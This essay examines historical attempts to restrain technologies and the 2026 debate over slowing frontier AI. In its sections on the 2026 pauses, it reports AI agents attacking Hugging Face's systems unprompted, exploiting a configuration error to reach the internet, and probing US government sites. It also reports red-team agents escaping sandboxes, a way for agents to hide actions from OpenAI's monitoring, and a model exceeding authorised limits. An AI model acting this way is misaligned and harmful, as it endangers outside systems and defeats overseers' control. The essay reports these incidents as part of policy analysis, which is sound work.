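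Britain's ban is closer to a modern export control. It began in the 1770s, a generation earlier than Barnett and colleagues suggest, and lasted until 1843. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill in Derbyshire in 1771. Samuel Slater, who had learned to work such machinery as an apprentice in England, had a similar mill running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. America's shortage of mechanics would have caused some of that 19-year delay even without the ban. But Britain mainly wanted to stay ahead, and it did for decades.

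### Nuclear power in the United States

From 1965 to 1973, American electricity companies ordered an average of 23 reactors a year. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission forecast that the country would have 825 to 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. In *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, the government economists Gielecki and Hewlett put capacity in May 1994 at 99 gigawatts. The last order of that era came in 1978, and companies completed none of the reactors they had ordered after 1973. According to *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development*, they cancelled about 120 reactors in all.

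The government made reactors much harder to build without ever banning them. Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) reports that the number of official guides to acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Regulators often applied new requirements to plants already under construction, so builders had to tear out and redo finished work. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) says that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build and cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s.

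Regulation caused only part of this increase. The Institute for Progress cites a 1980 study that attributed a 176% rise in costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s to regulation. That is a factor of about 2.8, well short of nine, though the periods don't quite match. A later study by researchers at MIT attributed at least 30% of the increase from 1976 to 1988 to regulation. According to MIT News, safety rules were one of many causes in that study, which also found that plants repeating an existing design cost more than the first plant. Demand for electricity was also growing more slowly, so companies needed fewer power stations of any kind.

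The decline began before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, though the accident made it worse. The Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985* counts 40 cancelled orders in the four years before the accident.

The number of operating reactors nevertheless rose from 39 in 1973 to 111 in 1991, because companies were still finishing plants they had ordered earlier. The number kept growing for 13 years after the last order, so anyone who used it to judge whether regulation had any effect would have been badly wrong.

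Other countries kept building nuclear reactors. France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, and AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that Chinese nuclear generation grew almost 800% in two decades, from a very low base. *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that American regulation also held back reactor research elsewhere, because countries still build designs from before 1970. This slightly overstates the case, since engineers have revised those designs considerably, but most new reactors are still cooled with ordinary water.

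Barnett and colleagues are right that substitutes made restraint easier, but the substitutes were not as good as the technologies being restrained. AI Impacts estimates that replacing coal with nuclear power for a fifth of American electricity would save $16 billion a year and prevent about 20,000 early deaths from air pollution. The financial estimate is shaky because it relies partly on South Korea's low construction costs, which an electricity company reported without an independent audit. The estimate of deaths is harder to dismiss. Germany closed its reactors too, and shutting half of them caused about 1,100 deaths a year, according to a study that AI Impacts cites. Governments can evidently restrain a technology with a large, though not overwhelming, advantage.

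### Supersonic airliners

Between the mid-1930s and the late 1950s, the cruising speed of airliners roughly tripled, from about 300 to more than 900 kilometres an hour. Many people expected the next generation to fly faster than sound. Britain and France were developing Concorde, and in June 1963 President Kennedy announced an American programme the day after the airline Pan Am reserved Concordes. By 1969 airlines had reserved about 120 of the supersonic aircraft Boeing was designing.

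People on the ground hear a loud boom when a supersonic aircraft passes. In 1964 the American government produced more than 1,200 booms over Oklahoma City to test how residents would react, and about a quarter of them said they couldn't learn to live with the noise. Congress stopped paying for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over land. Only 14 Concordes flew for airlines. The last retired in 2003, and today's airliners are no faster than those of 1960.

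It is hard to say how much of this the ban caused. Concorde burned far more fuel per passenger than an ordinary jet, and oil prices rose about fourfold in the winter after the ban. Pan Am gave up its Concordes two months before the FAA issued the rule. Even over the Atlantic, where supersonic flight remained legal, only the British and French national airlines operated Concorde. But the FAA had proposed the ban in 1970, so other airlines may have expected it. The lack of routes across America also gave manufacturers less reason to develop a cheaper successor.

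The FAA's ban on supersonic flight over land restricted only the use of supersonic aircraft, but it also removed much of the reward for developing them. It limited speed even though the problem was noise, so a manufacturer would have gained nothing by making the boom quieter. In January 2025, Boom Supersonic flew a test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground. That June, President Trump ordered the FAA to replace the 52-year-old ban with a noise standard.

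### Nuclear weapons

The Hiroshima bomb of 1945 had the power of about 15,000 tons of TNT. The largest bomb ever tested, which the Soviet Union exploded in October 1961, had the power of about 50 million tons. In between, the record doubled about every 16 months on average. Someone who extended that trend would have predicted a bomb of ten billion tons by 1972. Matthijs Maas, who studies how law can govern AI, notes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that the physicist Edward Teller planned a weapon of that size, but it was never built.

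Nobody has tested a nuclear bomb larger than the one the Soviet Union exploded in 1961. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which left them no practical place to test a larger one. But they had little use for bigger bombs anyway, especially once missiles became accurate enough to destroy a target with a small one. The treaty didn't stop other improvements, because testing moved underground, where both superpowers carried out more tests than they had before 1963.

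The spread of nuclear weapons is a better test of whether governments can restrain a technology that gives its holder a decisive advantage. In March 1963 Kennedy feared that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Today there are nine. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments undertook or considered, and most of them ended without a bomb.

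The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, probably helped limit their spread. The high cost of a weapons programme and American pressure on allies such as South Korea and Taiwan probably helped too. The United States also promised to defend its allies, which gave them a partial substitute for nuclear weapons of their own. This fits the criterion of Barnett and colleagues, but it also means that governments can create the substitutes on which restraint depends.

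The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was least effective against the states that most wanted a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The great powers kept their weapons, so efforts to rid the world of them have failed so far. Efforts to limit how many countries have them have gone better than Kennedy feared.

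### Encryption

American law treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon left the country. The government investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case without charging him, although Barnett and colleagues write that it prosecuted developers. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while letting officials obtain the keys. A researcher soon found a way to block that access, and hardly anyone bought the chip.

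Barnett and colleagues say that these efforts collapsed within five years. That is about right for the Clipper chip, but the main export limits lasted until January 2000, almost nine years after PGP. In the meantime, companies sold weaker products abroad. The export version of Netscape's web browser used 40-bit keys, of which there are only about a trillion. In 1995 a French researcher found one in eight days by trying them on about 120 computers. The American version used 128-bit keys, of which there are about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many.

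The government couldn't stop a determined foreigner from using strong encryption, but for years it affected the encryption that ordinary customers got. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export keys, which left their users open to attack.

Encryption was unusually hard to control because one person could write the program at home, anyone could copy it for free, and banks and online shops needed it. A government trying to recall an open-weight model would face much the same difficulty. The comparison is weaker for rules on development, because training a new frontier model takes a lot of hardware.

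### Solar power

Policy sped up the trend in solar power. Between 1976 and 2019 the price of solar panels fell by more than 99%, and each doubling of the total capacity ever installed cut it by about 20%. The price therefore fell faster when people installed panels faster. At that rate, the price falls by about 11% a year if total capacity doubles every two years, and by about 5% a year if it doubles every four.

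Governments strongly influenced that pace. From 2000, for example, Germany guaranteed producers of solar electricity 20 years of prices well above the market rate. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated in 2018 that policies to enlarge the market accounted for about 60% of the fall in the cost of solar panels between 1980 and 2012.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* reports that nuclear reactors also became cheaper with each doubling of capacity, but only until about 1970. Regulation and public opposition then raised costs directly, and because companies built fewer reactors, they had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

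Solar power is poor evidence about bans because governments subsidized it, and a subsidy pays people to do something they may already want to do. It is better evidence that a smooth trend can depend heavily on policy.

### Technologies that people left alone

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have pursued much more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. One is genetic engineering of humans, which countries have barely pursued even without an explicit agreement. Another is vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

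Grace also thinks that economic incentives are weaker than people assume, even where nobody objects to a technology. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, when he noticed that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. The potential benefit was enormous, since bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930.

AI Impacts, which Grace co-founded, has studied such cases more systematically. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that it has investigated (nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials) and eleven that it has not.

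One form of geoengineering would cool the planet by spreading particles high in the atmosphere. AI Impacts puts the benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at about a thousandth of that, yet scientists and activists have prevented even small experiments. In challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines more than a month earlier, but the first COVID-19 challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

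AI Impacts acknowledges the main weakness of these examples, which is that it isn't clear who could have made money from the technologies. A company that cooled the planet, for instance, couldn't charge everyone who benefited. Barnett and colleagues' claim is about technologies that make their owners richer or more powerful than their rivals, so these cases don't test it very well.

Maas's longer list includes nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and a Soviet computer network that might have become an early internet. He argues that such lists are probably too short because abandoned technologies leave few traces. People remember the weapons that appeared and the treaties that failed, but pay little attention to proposals that nobody built. Historians may then assume that an abandoned proposal would never have worked, even if the people who dropped it were worried about the risk.

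Maas is probably right about the records, but they can also leave out violations. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. For years, an outsider would have counted this as restraint. Some entries on Maas's list are also doubtful. He says that Japan's shoguns banned firearms for 250 years, but they only restricted gunmaking, and many villagers kept guns to protect their crops.

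A list of technologies that people abandoned is enough to refute the claim that restraint never happens, but it can't show how often restraint works, because it leaves out the attempts that failed. Maas accepts that many projects ended because they seemed too expensive or unlikely to work, and says only that restraint is more common than people expect.

### How AI differs

AI may be harder to restrain than most of these technologies because it pays off sooner. A commenter on *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later, whereas a reactor takes much longer. This would make it harder for politicians to support strict regulation of AI. AI Impacts also expects that companies can capture more of the value from AI than from nuclear power or geoengineering. Maas adds that people more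 readily gave up technologies that took a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way, which isn't true of AI.

A reactor is also easier to recognise. AI Impacts notes that an inspector may struggle to tell whether a data centre is training an AI or updating a search engine, so it is harder to check what a large data centre is doing than to find it. Earlier regulators could also tolerate some failures, since two badly run reactors are roughly twice as dangerous as one. If a single AI system could endanger the whole world, even regulation as effective as that of nuclear power would be inadequate, though it would still have some effect.

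People were also more afraid of some of these technologies than they are of AI. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a halt to work on superintelligence. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on its website, accepts that people associate nuclear power with bombs and AI with harmless tools like ChatGPT, but argues that they would support a ban if they understood the danger. That may be true, but it is a prediction, and people who expect AI to make them richer have a reason to resist the message.

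The same page mentions that the United States strictly regulates drugs, housing and many other things, and that every state requires hairdressers to pass an exam. These exams have not stopped hairdressing, so a long list of regulated industries is weaker evidence than it seems that governments can hold back a technology. Uranium is a better example, because no private company may enrich it without government oversight, however profitable that would be.

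### If one country stops

According to the rivalry argument, a country gains nothing by stopping, because another will continue and take the advantage. Supporters of the American supersonic airliner made this argument about Concorde. Congress stopped the American project anyway, while Britain and France continued and never recovered what they had spent on developing Concorde. The argument failed in this case because continuing brought no large advantage.

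Grace examines the argument with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build a weapon, which costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. If your rival holds back, you gain nine by building and nothing by holding back. If your rival builds, you lose one by building too and ten by holding back. So building is the better choice whatever your rival does, even though you would both be better off if neither built than if both did.

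She then supposes that building might destroy everything, which costs each player ten units whoever built the weapon. At a 50% risk, a player who builds alone can expect to lose one unit, so it is better to hold back if the rival does. If the rival builds, building costs six on average and holding back costs ten, so it is better to build. Her numbers imply the following choices at other levels of risk:

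| Risk that building destroys everything | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Hold back | Build |
| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

Grace made up the payoffs, so the exact percentages mean nothing, but the game shows that rivalry doesn't always force both sides to race. In the middle row, each player wants to do whatever the other does, and an agreement can last if each believes the other will keep it. But the players' choices depend on how much risk they see, so a government that thinks AI is fairly safe will want to build it whatever its rivals do, even if its scientists are right to fear it greatly.

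Even governments that would prefer a joint halt need some way to check that others have stopped, because a government that suspects its rivals of cheating has a reason to cheat too. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left underground nuclear tests legal partly because the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on inspections to distinguish them from earthquakes. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale.

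An agreement is also more likely to fail as the number of capable rivals grows. Suppose each country independently has a 95% chance of complying for ten years. The chance that all of them comply is 90% with two countries, 60% with ten and 21% with thirty. A single violator can ruin the agreement if it is nearly as capable as the countries that stopped, though it may not if it is far behind.

The rivalry argument is strong when the advantage is large, cheating is hard to detect and many rivals could build the technology. Encryption met all three conditions. Nuclear weapons offered a huge advantage, but few countries could make the material for them, and inspectors could look for the plants that produced it.

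Grace suspects that people tend to treat any pressure to build AI as infinitely strong, and any delay that can't last forever as no delay at all, though she admits this may be unfair to them. That mistake is easy to make with these histories because every restriction was incomplete, even though several lasted for decades.

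## What has happened when AI development was restricted

Restrictions on AI development go back about four years. In that time only one government measure, the American ban on selling advanced chips to China, has directly limited how much compute some developers could get. The European and American statutes impose duties on developers but do not cap training. Most of the other restrictions were companies pausing part of their own work for a few weeks.

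### American chip exports to China

In October 2022 the United States required companies to get a licence before selling the most powerful AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China. Legally the rules bind the sellers, chiefly Nvidia, but the government meant to restrict Chinese developers. In the more than four years since, it has changed what the rules cover several times.

Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market. The H800 calculated about as fast as the restricted H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. Washington banned the H800 in October 2023, and Nvidia replaced it with the H20, which does the calculations used for training at about 15% of the H100's speed. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer. In January 2026 it agreed to consider applications to sell the H200, which is more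 than six times as fast as the H20, up to a limit on total sales. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026) reports that in August Nvidia still included no revenue from Chinese data centres in its forecast. China had been discouraging its companies from buying Nvidia's chips since 2025 to help its own chip makers.

Chinese developers seem to have had less compute. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's known large AI clusters and China about 15%, though its count covered only a small part of the total. Epoch also found that the training compute of leading Chinese language models had grown about threefold a year since late 2021, compared with fivefold elsewhere, which over three years amounts to 27-fold growth compared with 125-fold. US export controls can't explain all of this difference,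 because the slower growth began almost a year before they did.

On Epoch's Capabilities Index, the best Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. If capability grew in proportion to compute, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, a Chinese developer that was level with the American frontier in late 2021 would have been almost a year behind by the end of 2024. The gap has usually been smaller than that, probably because followers can copy the leaders.

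People who think the controls failed usually cite the Chinese company DeepSeek. Hindustan Times' *Dario Amodei doubles down on AI risks, and calls out the industry* compares the $5.5 million or so that DeepSeek claimed for training its V3 model with the $70 million to $100 million that Google and OpenAI spent on Gemini 1.0 Ultra and GPT-4. DeepSeek's figure covers only the final training run, not the experiments before it. V3 also came out 21 months after GPT-4. Over 21 months, the compute needed for the same result falls to about a seventh if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and to about a twenty-third if it grows sixfold every year. The reported costs differ by a factor of 13 to 18, which is within that range, so ordinary progress in methods could account for the whole difference.

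DeepSeek also trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules. V3 is therefore better evidence that the limit was badly drawn than that a developer can do without good chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had postponed its next model after failing to train it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

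Smugglers brought some restricted chips into China, and Chinese companies could rent others in foreign data centres, which the rules did not generally forbid. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in during 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. That middle estimate is less than the roughly 200,000 chips that Musk's company xAI had in a single data centre in Memphis by early 2025. On these estimates, the evasion weakened the controls but did not come close to cancelling them.

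Nobody knows how far behind Chinese developers would be without the controls, so the seven-month gap doesn't measure what the controls achieved. A defender of the futility claim can fairly say that seven months is a small gain for four years of effort, and that the controls gave China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. But the US government meant to keep a rival behind, and left the companies at the frontier free to buy as many chips as they could afford. The controls are therefore decent evidence that a government can reduce the compute of developers it has no authority over, but they don't show what would happen if it limited the leading developers.

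### The letter of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from technology, published an open letter asking all AI developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

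No leading developer agreed to the six-month pause proposed in the March 2023 open letter, and no government imposed one. Google kept building Gemini. Anthropic released a new model in July, and Musk announced xAI the same month. Altman told the Senate in May that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he did not present this as compliance with the letter.

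The episode shows only that a request without any means of enforcement failed, though it is often cited as proof that a pause can't work. The companies also thought a pause was not worth having, which is a different objection from saying that it was impossible. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thinks the idea made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

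### The pauses of 2026

Three years later, companies did stop some of their work. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Agents are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI was also finding signs that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might be dangerously good at breaking into computer networks.

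OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It also stopped using frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet, then resumed that work piece by piece. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August.

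Anthropic also had incidents. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outsiders and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and expected to have to pause again.

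OpenAI's pause in frontier model training lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October and that OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October, three weeks later. Outsiders had learned of the pause itself when it was almost half over.

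| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks in summer |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training | Several weeks in summer |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October |

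OpenAI also shelved a release. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but that the model did not reliably stay within what testers had authorised it to do. Shelving a release keeps a finished model from customers, but people inside the company can still learn from it and build the next one.

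The pauses led to some definite repairs. During the second one, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool used in much of the software that runs websites. The Straits Times also reports that METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI, had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations it had fixed the faults in the safeguards it relied on, but they had not verified this.

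Companies adopted these pauses voluntarily, not because regulation required them. Each company chose what to stop and when to restart, and its competitors were free to continue. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that a government could enforce one, particularly a long one. But they do suggest that a company can choose to pause despite competition. OpenAI stopped work on its best models twice in one summer and autumn, when Anthropic was at least its equal, and admitted that this caused great cost and delay. Pressure from lawmakers and the prospect of another embarrassing incident may have made the decision easier.

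### Whether a short pause would show on a chart

Charts of AI capability show no gap for these weeks, and someone might conclude that the pauses changed nothing. But the charts could not have shown one. The top score on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, has been rising by about 15 points a year. If every developer in the world had stopped all progress for two weeks, the loss would have been

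15 × 14/365 ≈ 0.6 points.

Epoch's revisions have changed scores by up to a point. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. METR's time horizons are even less precise. With a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon grows by about 8% in two weeks, far less than METR's margin of error.

The real pauses were also much smaller than the one in this calculation. They affected parts of the work at one or two companies, and staff could spend the time on experiments they would otherwise have run later. Any effect on the frontier must have been well under 0.6 points, so nobody can use the charts to show that the pauses slowed AI down either.

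A halt in progress would have to last for months to be visible. A six-month halt would leave scores about 7.5 points lower than they would otherwise be, roughly the gap between o1 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released eight months apart.

OpenAI's new monitoring isn't called a pause, but it may delay the company longer than either of the pauses that made the news. OpenAI estimates that checking its models' behaviour takes extra compute equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. If that applied to all of its compute, and compute grew 3.3-fold a year, the monitoring would use about eight weeks' worth of compute growth. The actual delay is shorter because OpenAI doesn't monitor everything in this way.

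### Two companies and two countries

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic attracted so much attention because the two companies account for a large share of the frontier. Borretti (2026) builds an argument on this in *On Inevitability*. He objects that people call artificial superintelligence inevitable without giving a date. Almost anything may happen over a million years, including human extinction, but that is no reason to bring it about now. He would have people say "inevitable within ten years", a claim that could turn out to be wrong.

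Borretti then argues that the dated claim is false. He counts two frontier companies, both in the same city, which have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to move the frontier slightly. The few people able to do the work keep moving between companies, and the companies adopt the same methods at about the same time. Only the United States and China are competing. He thinks it would have been easier to call the spread of nuclear weapons inevitable when Sweden, Switzerland and Indonesia all wanted them. His argument would not apply if a lone genius could build frontier AI with the right algorithm and a laptop, but nobody is building it that way.

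This argument is good on where a rule would have to apply but weaker on how long the rule would last, because more companies are a few months behind the frontier than at it. If OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped tomorrow, Google would continue, and the best Chinese developers would pass the two companies' last models in well under a year if they kept their recent pace. Falling costs would later bring in more developers, and a rule that covered two companies would have to expand to cover ten.

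Borretti also says that the AI companies have little political power to resist regulation. This seems to matter less than he thought, because in September 2026, after he wrote, the heads of several leading companies asked for a slowdown and the US president refused.

He says little about rivalry with China. If Americans can understand that superintelligence would be a catastrophe, he writes, so can the Chinese, and neither government wants to destroy itself. That may be true, but both governments would first have to believe that superintelligence would be a catastrophe, and a government that expects AI to bring power and wealth has no reason to accept his bargain.

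The year before, Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, had given a more careful reply based on international rivalry in a comment on Sharpe (2025), *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*. Shulman agrees that the United States and China could each forbid their own companies to race towards dangerous systems, but he opposes a pause by the United States alone. He argues that it would narrow the American lead, leaving the United States less time to work on safety when the most dangerous systems arrived. He favours an agreement between states, and warns campaigners against intermediate goals that would make things much worse if the agreement never came.

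Another commenter, Larks, thought of three ways in which a pause by one country might turn out differently:

- The other country might gain such a large lead that it could afford to be careful.
- It might feel less hurry and pause as well.
- It might slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips.

Shulman considered the first two unlikely. He saw some truth in the third but thought the gap would still close and most of the slowing would come early, when it mattered least.

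The evidence from export controls supports Larks's third possibility more than Shulman allowed, because Chinese developers have kept closer to the frontier than their compute would suggest. Copying is the most likely reason, though nobody has tested this.

A slowdown would also use up a lead more gradually than a pause would. Suppose that the United States is seven months ahead of China, and that a law slows American progress by a quarter while China continues at its old speed. The lead would shrink by a quarter of a month every month and last 28 months, compared with seven months if American progress stopped completely. Shulman's objection is therefore strongest against a long, total pause by one country, and much weaker against modest rules that two governments could revise as they watched each other.

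In the same discussion, Matthew Barnett, one of the founders of Mechanize, denied that AI companies are trapped in a race they would all prefer to leave. He argued that each company already has a reason to weigh the risk of extinction against the benefits of AI, because extinction would kill the people who build AI along with everyone else and the benefits would also spread widely. He thinks companies go ahead because they estimate the risks and benefits differently from their critics.

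This argument is hard to reconcile with *The future of AI is already written*, which Barnett co-wrote. That essay relies on competition that nobody can escape, but if developers build AI because of what they believe about its risks, new evidence could change their minds and the course of AI. Barnett's account of the incentives is also too generous. Everyone would share equally in extinction but not in the profits or military power, and a company can do a lot of damage to outsiders through cyberattacks without suffering much itself.

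### How Amodei changed his mind

Amodei is one of the people whose estimates have changed. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, he called progress in AI "inexorable", the word Senator Blumenthal had used in 2023, and "driven by forces too powerful to stop". But in the same passage he wrote that "we can't stop the bus, but we can steer it", and that people can change the order in which things are built, the uses they choose and how they introduce AI to society.

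Even then he did not think the speed was entirely fixed. He argued that strict export controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use part of it to make AI safer before going further. Without the controls, he expected the two sides to arrive together, and he thought any slowdown would then be essentially impossible.

Amodei's next long essay on the risks, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), called the arrival of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". He rejected any substantial slowdown as untenable because authoritarian countries would continue development, though he again thought a slight one possible if democracies denied those countries chips. At Davos that month, he and Hassabis discussed slowing down and gave "geopolitical adversaries" as the reason they couldn't, according to the Hindustan Times. By June, in *Policy on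 the AI Exponential*, Amodei was comparing the pace of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

In September he wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI had been speeding up AI development since about that summer. The other was his fear that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

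His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He pointed out that some agreements between competitors would need government support to be legal. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he still wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China.

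In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned part of this into proposals for legislation in November. The law he outlined would require risk assessments, tests and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own development entirely, and control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. In the same essay, he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

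Amodei has changed his mind about slowing AI, though not about stopping it. In January he thought a substantial slowdown was untenable, but by November he wanted one written into law. He never explains why coordination would now be easier. Both of his stated reasons are about how badly the world needs a slowdown, and neither makes China more likely to agree to one. He still thinks compliance would be hard to verify.

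CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called AI's growth a warning sign that the industry needed to slow down. Opponents of regulation cite the same growth as proof that slowing down is impossible.

Anthropic's head also has an interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its head proposed slowing the race down. A rule that holds every company at its present speed can benefit the leader. Karpf accepts that the concern may be genuine, and agrees that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money, but he doesn't want the companies to write the rules.

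Others think the proposals are too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Amodei must believe careful management can make AI safe, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of racing to build AI while encouraging competitors to be responsible. If even the most responsible company is not nearly careful enough, persuading the others to copy it would not make up for speeding up the race.

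### Supporters, opponents and the two governments

The September essay followed a public letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Employees of AI companies and other safety experts signed the letter after the attack on Hugging Face, asking for coordination between countries. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that the industry should start building tools to coordinate the pace across companies and countries.

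In agreeing with Amodei, Altman changed his position more than Amodei had. At an earlier Senate hearing, Altman had called compulsory vetting before release disastrous, but now he said that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. Musk had signed the 2023 letter, but his support in 2026 was more guarded. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Keeping them from the public would not restrict the unreleased models that METR linked to Anthropic's faster progress.

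According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, and mentioned that Meta had held back one of its own models. His example supports leaving such decisions to each company, but it doesn't show that a common rule would fail.

President Trump's refusal mattered more. He said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and accused people of wanting to stop American progress because the country was far ahead of China. Amodei had argued that the same lead allowed the United States to be careful. Whether a lead is a reason to slow down depends on what one expects of advanced AI, and Trump considers the fears about AI exaggerated.

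Chinese reactions were also negative. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from governing the technology. The suspicion was partly justified, since the plan combined cooperation with continued restrictions on chips. Alberto concluded that the slowdown would not happen.

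In September, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on internal controls, with an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, courts can't enforce it, and it doesn't limit training or the pace of progress. It could still make the eventual systems somewhat safer if the auditors are given enough access.

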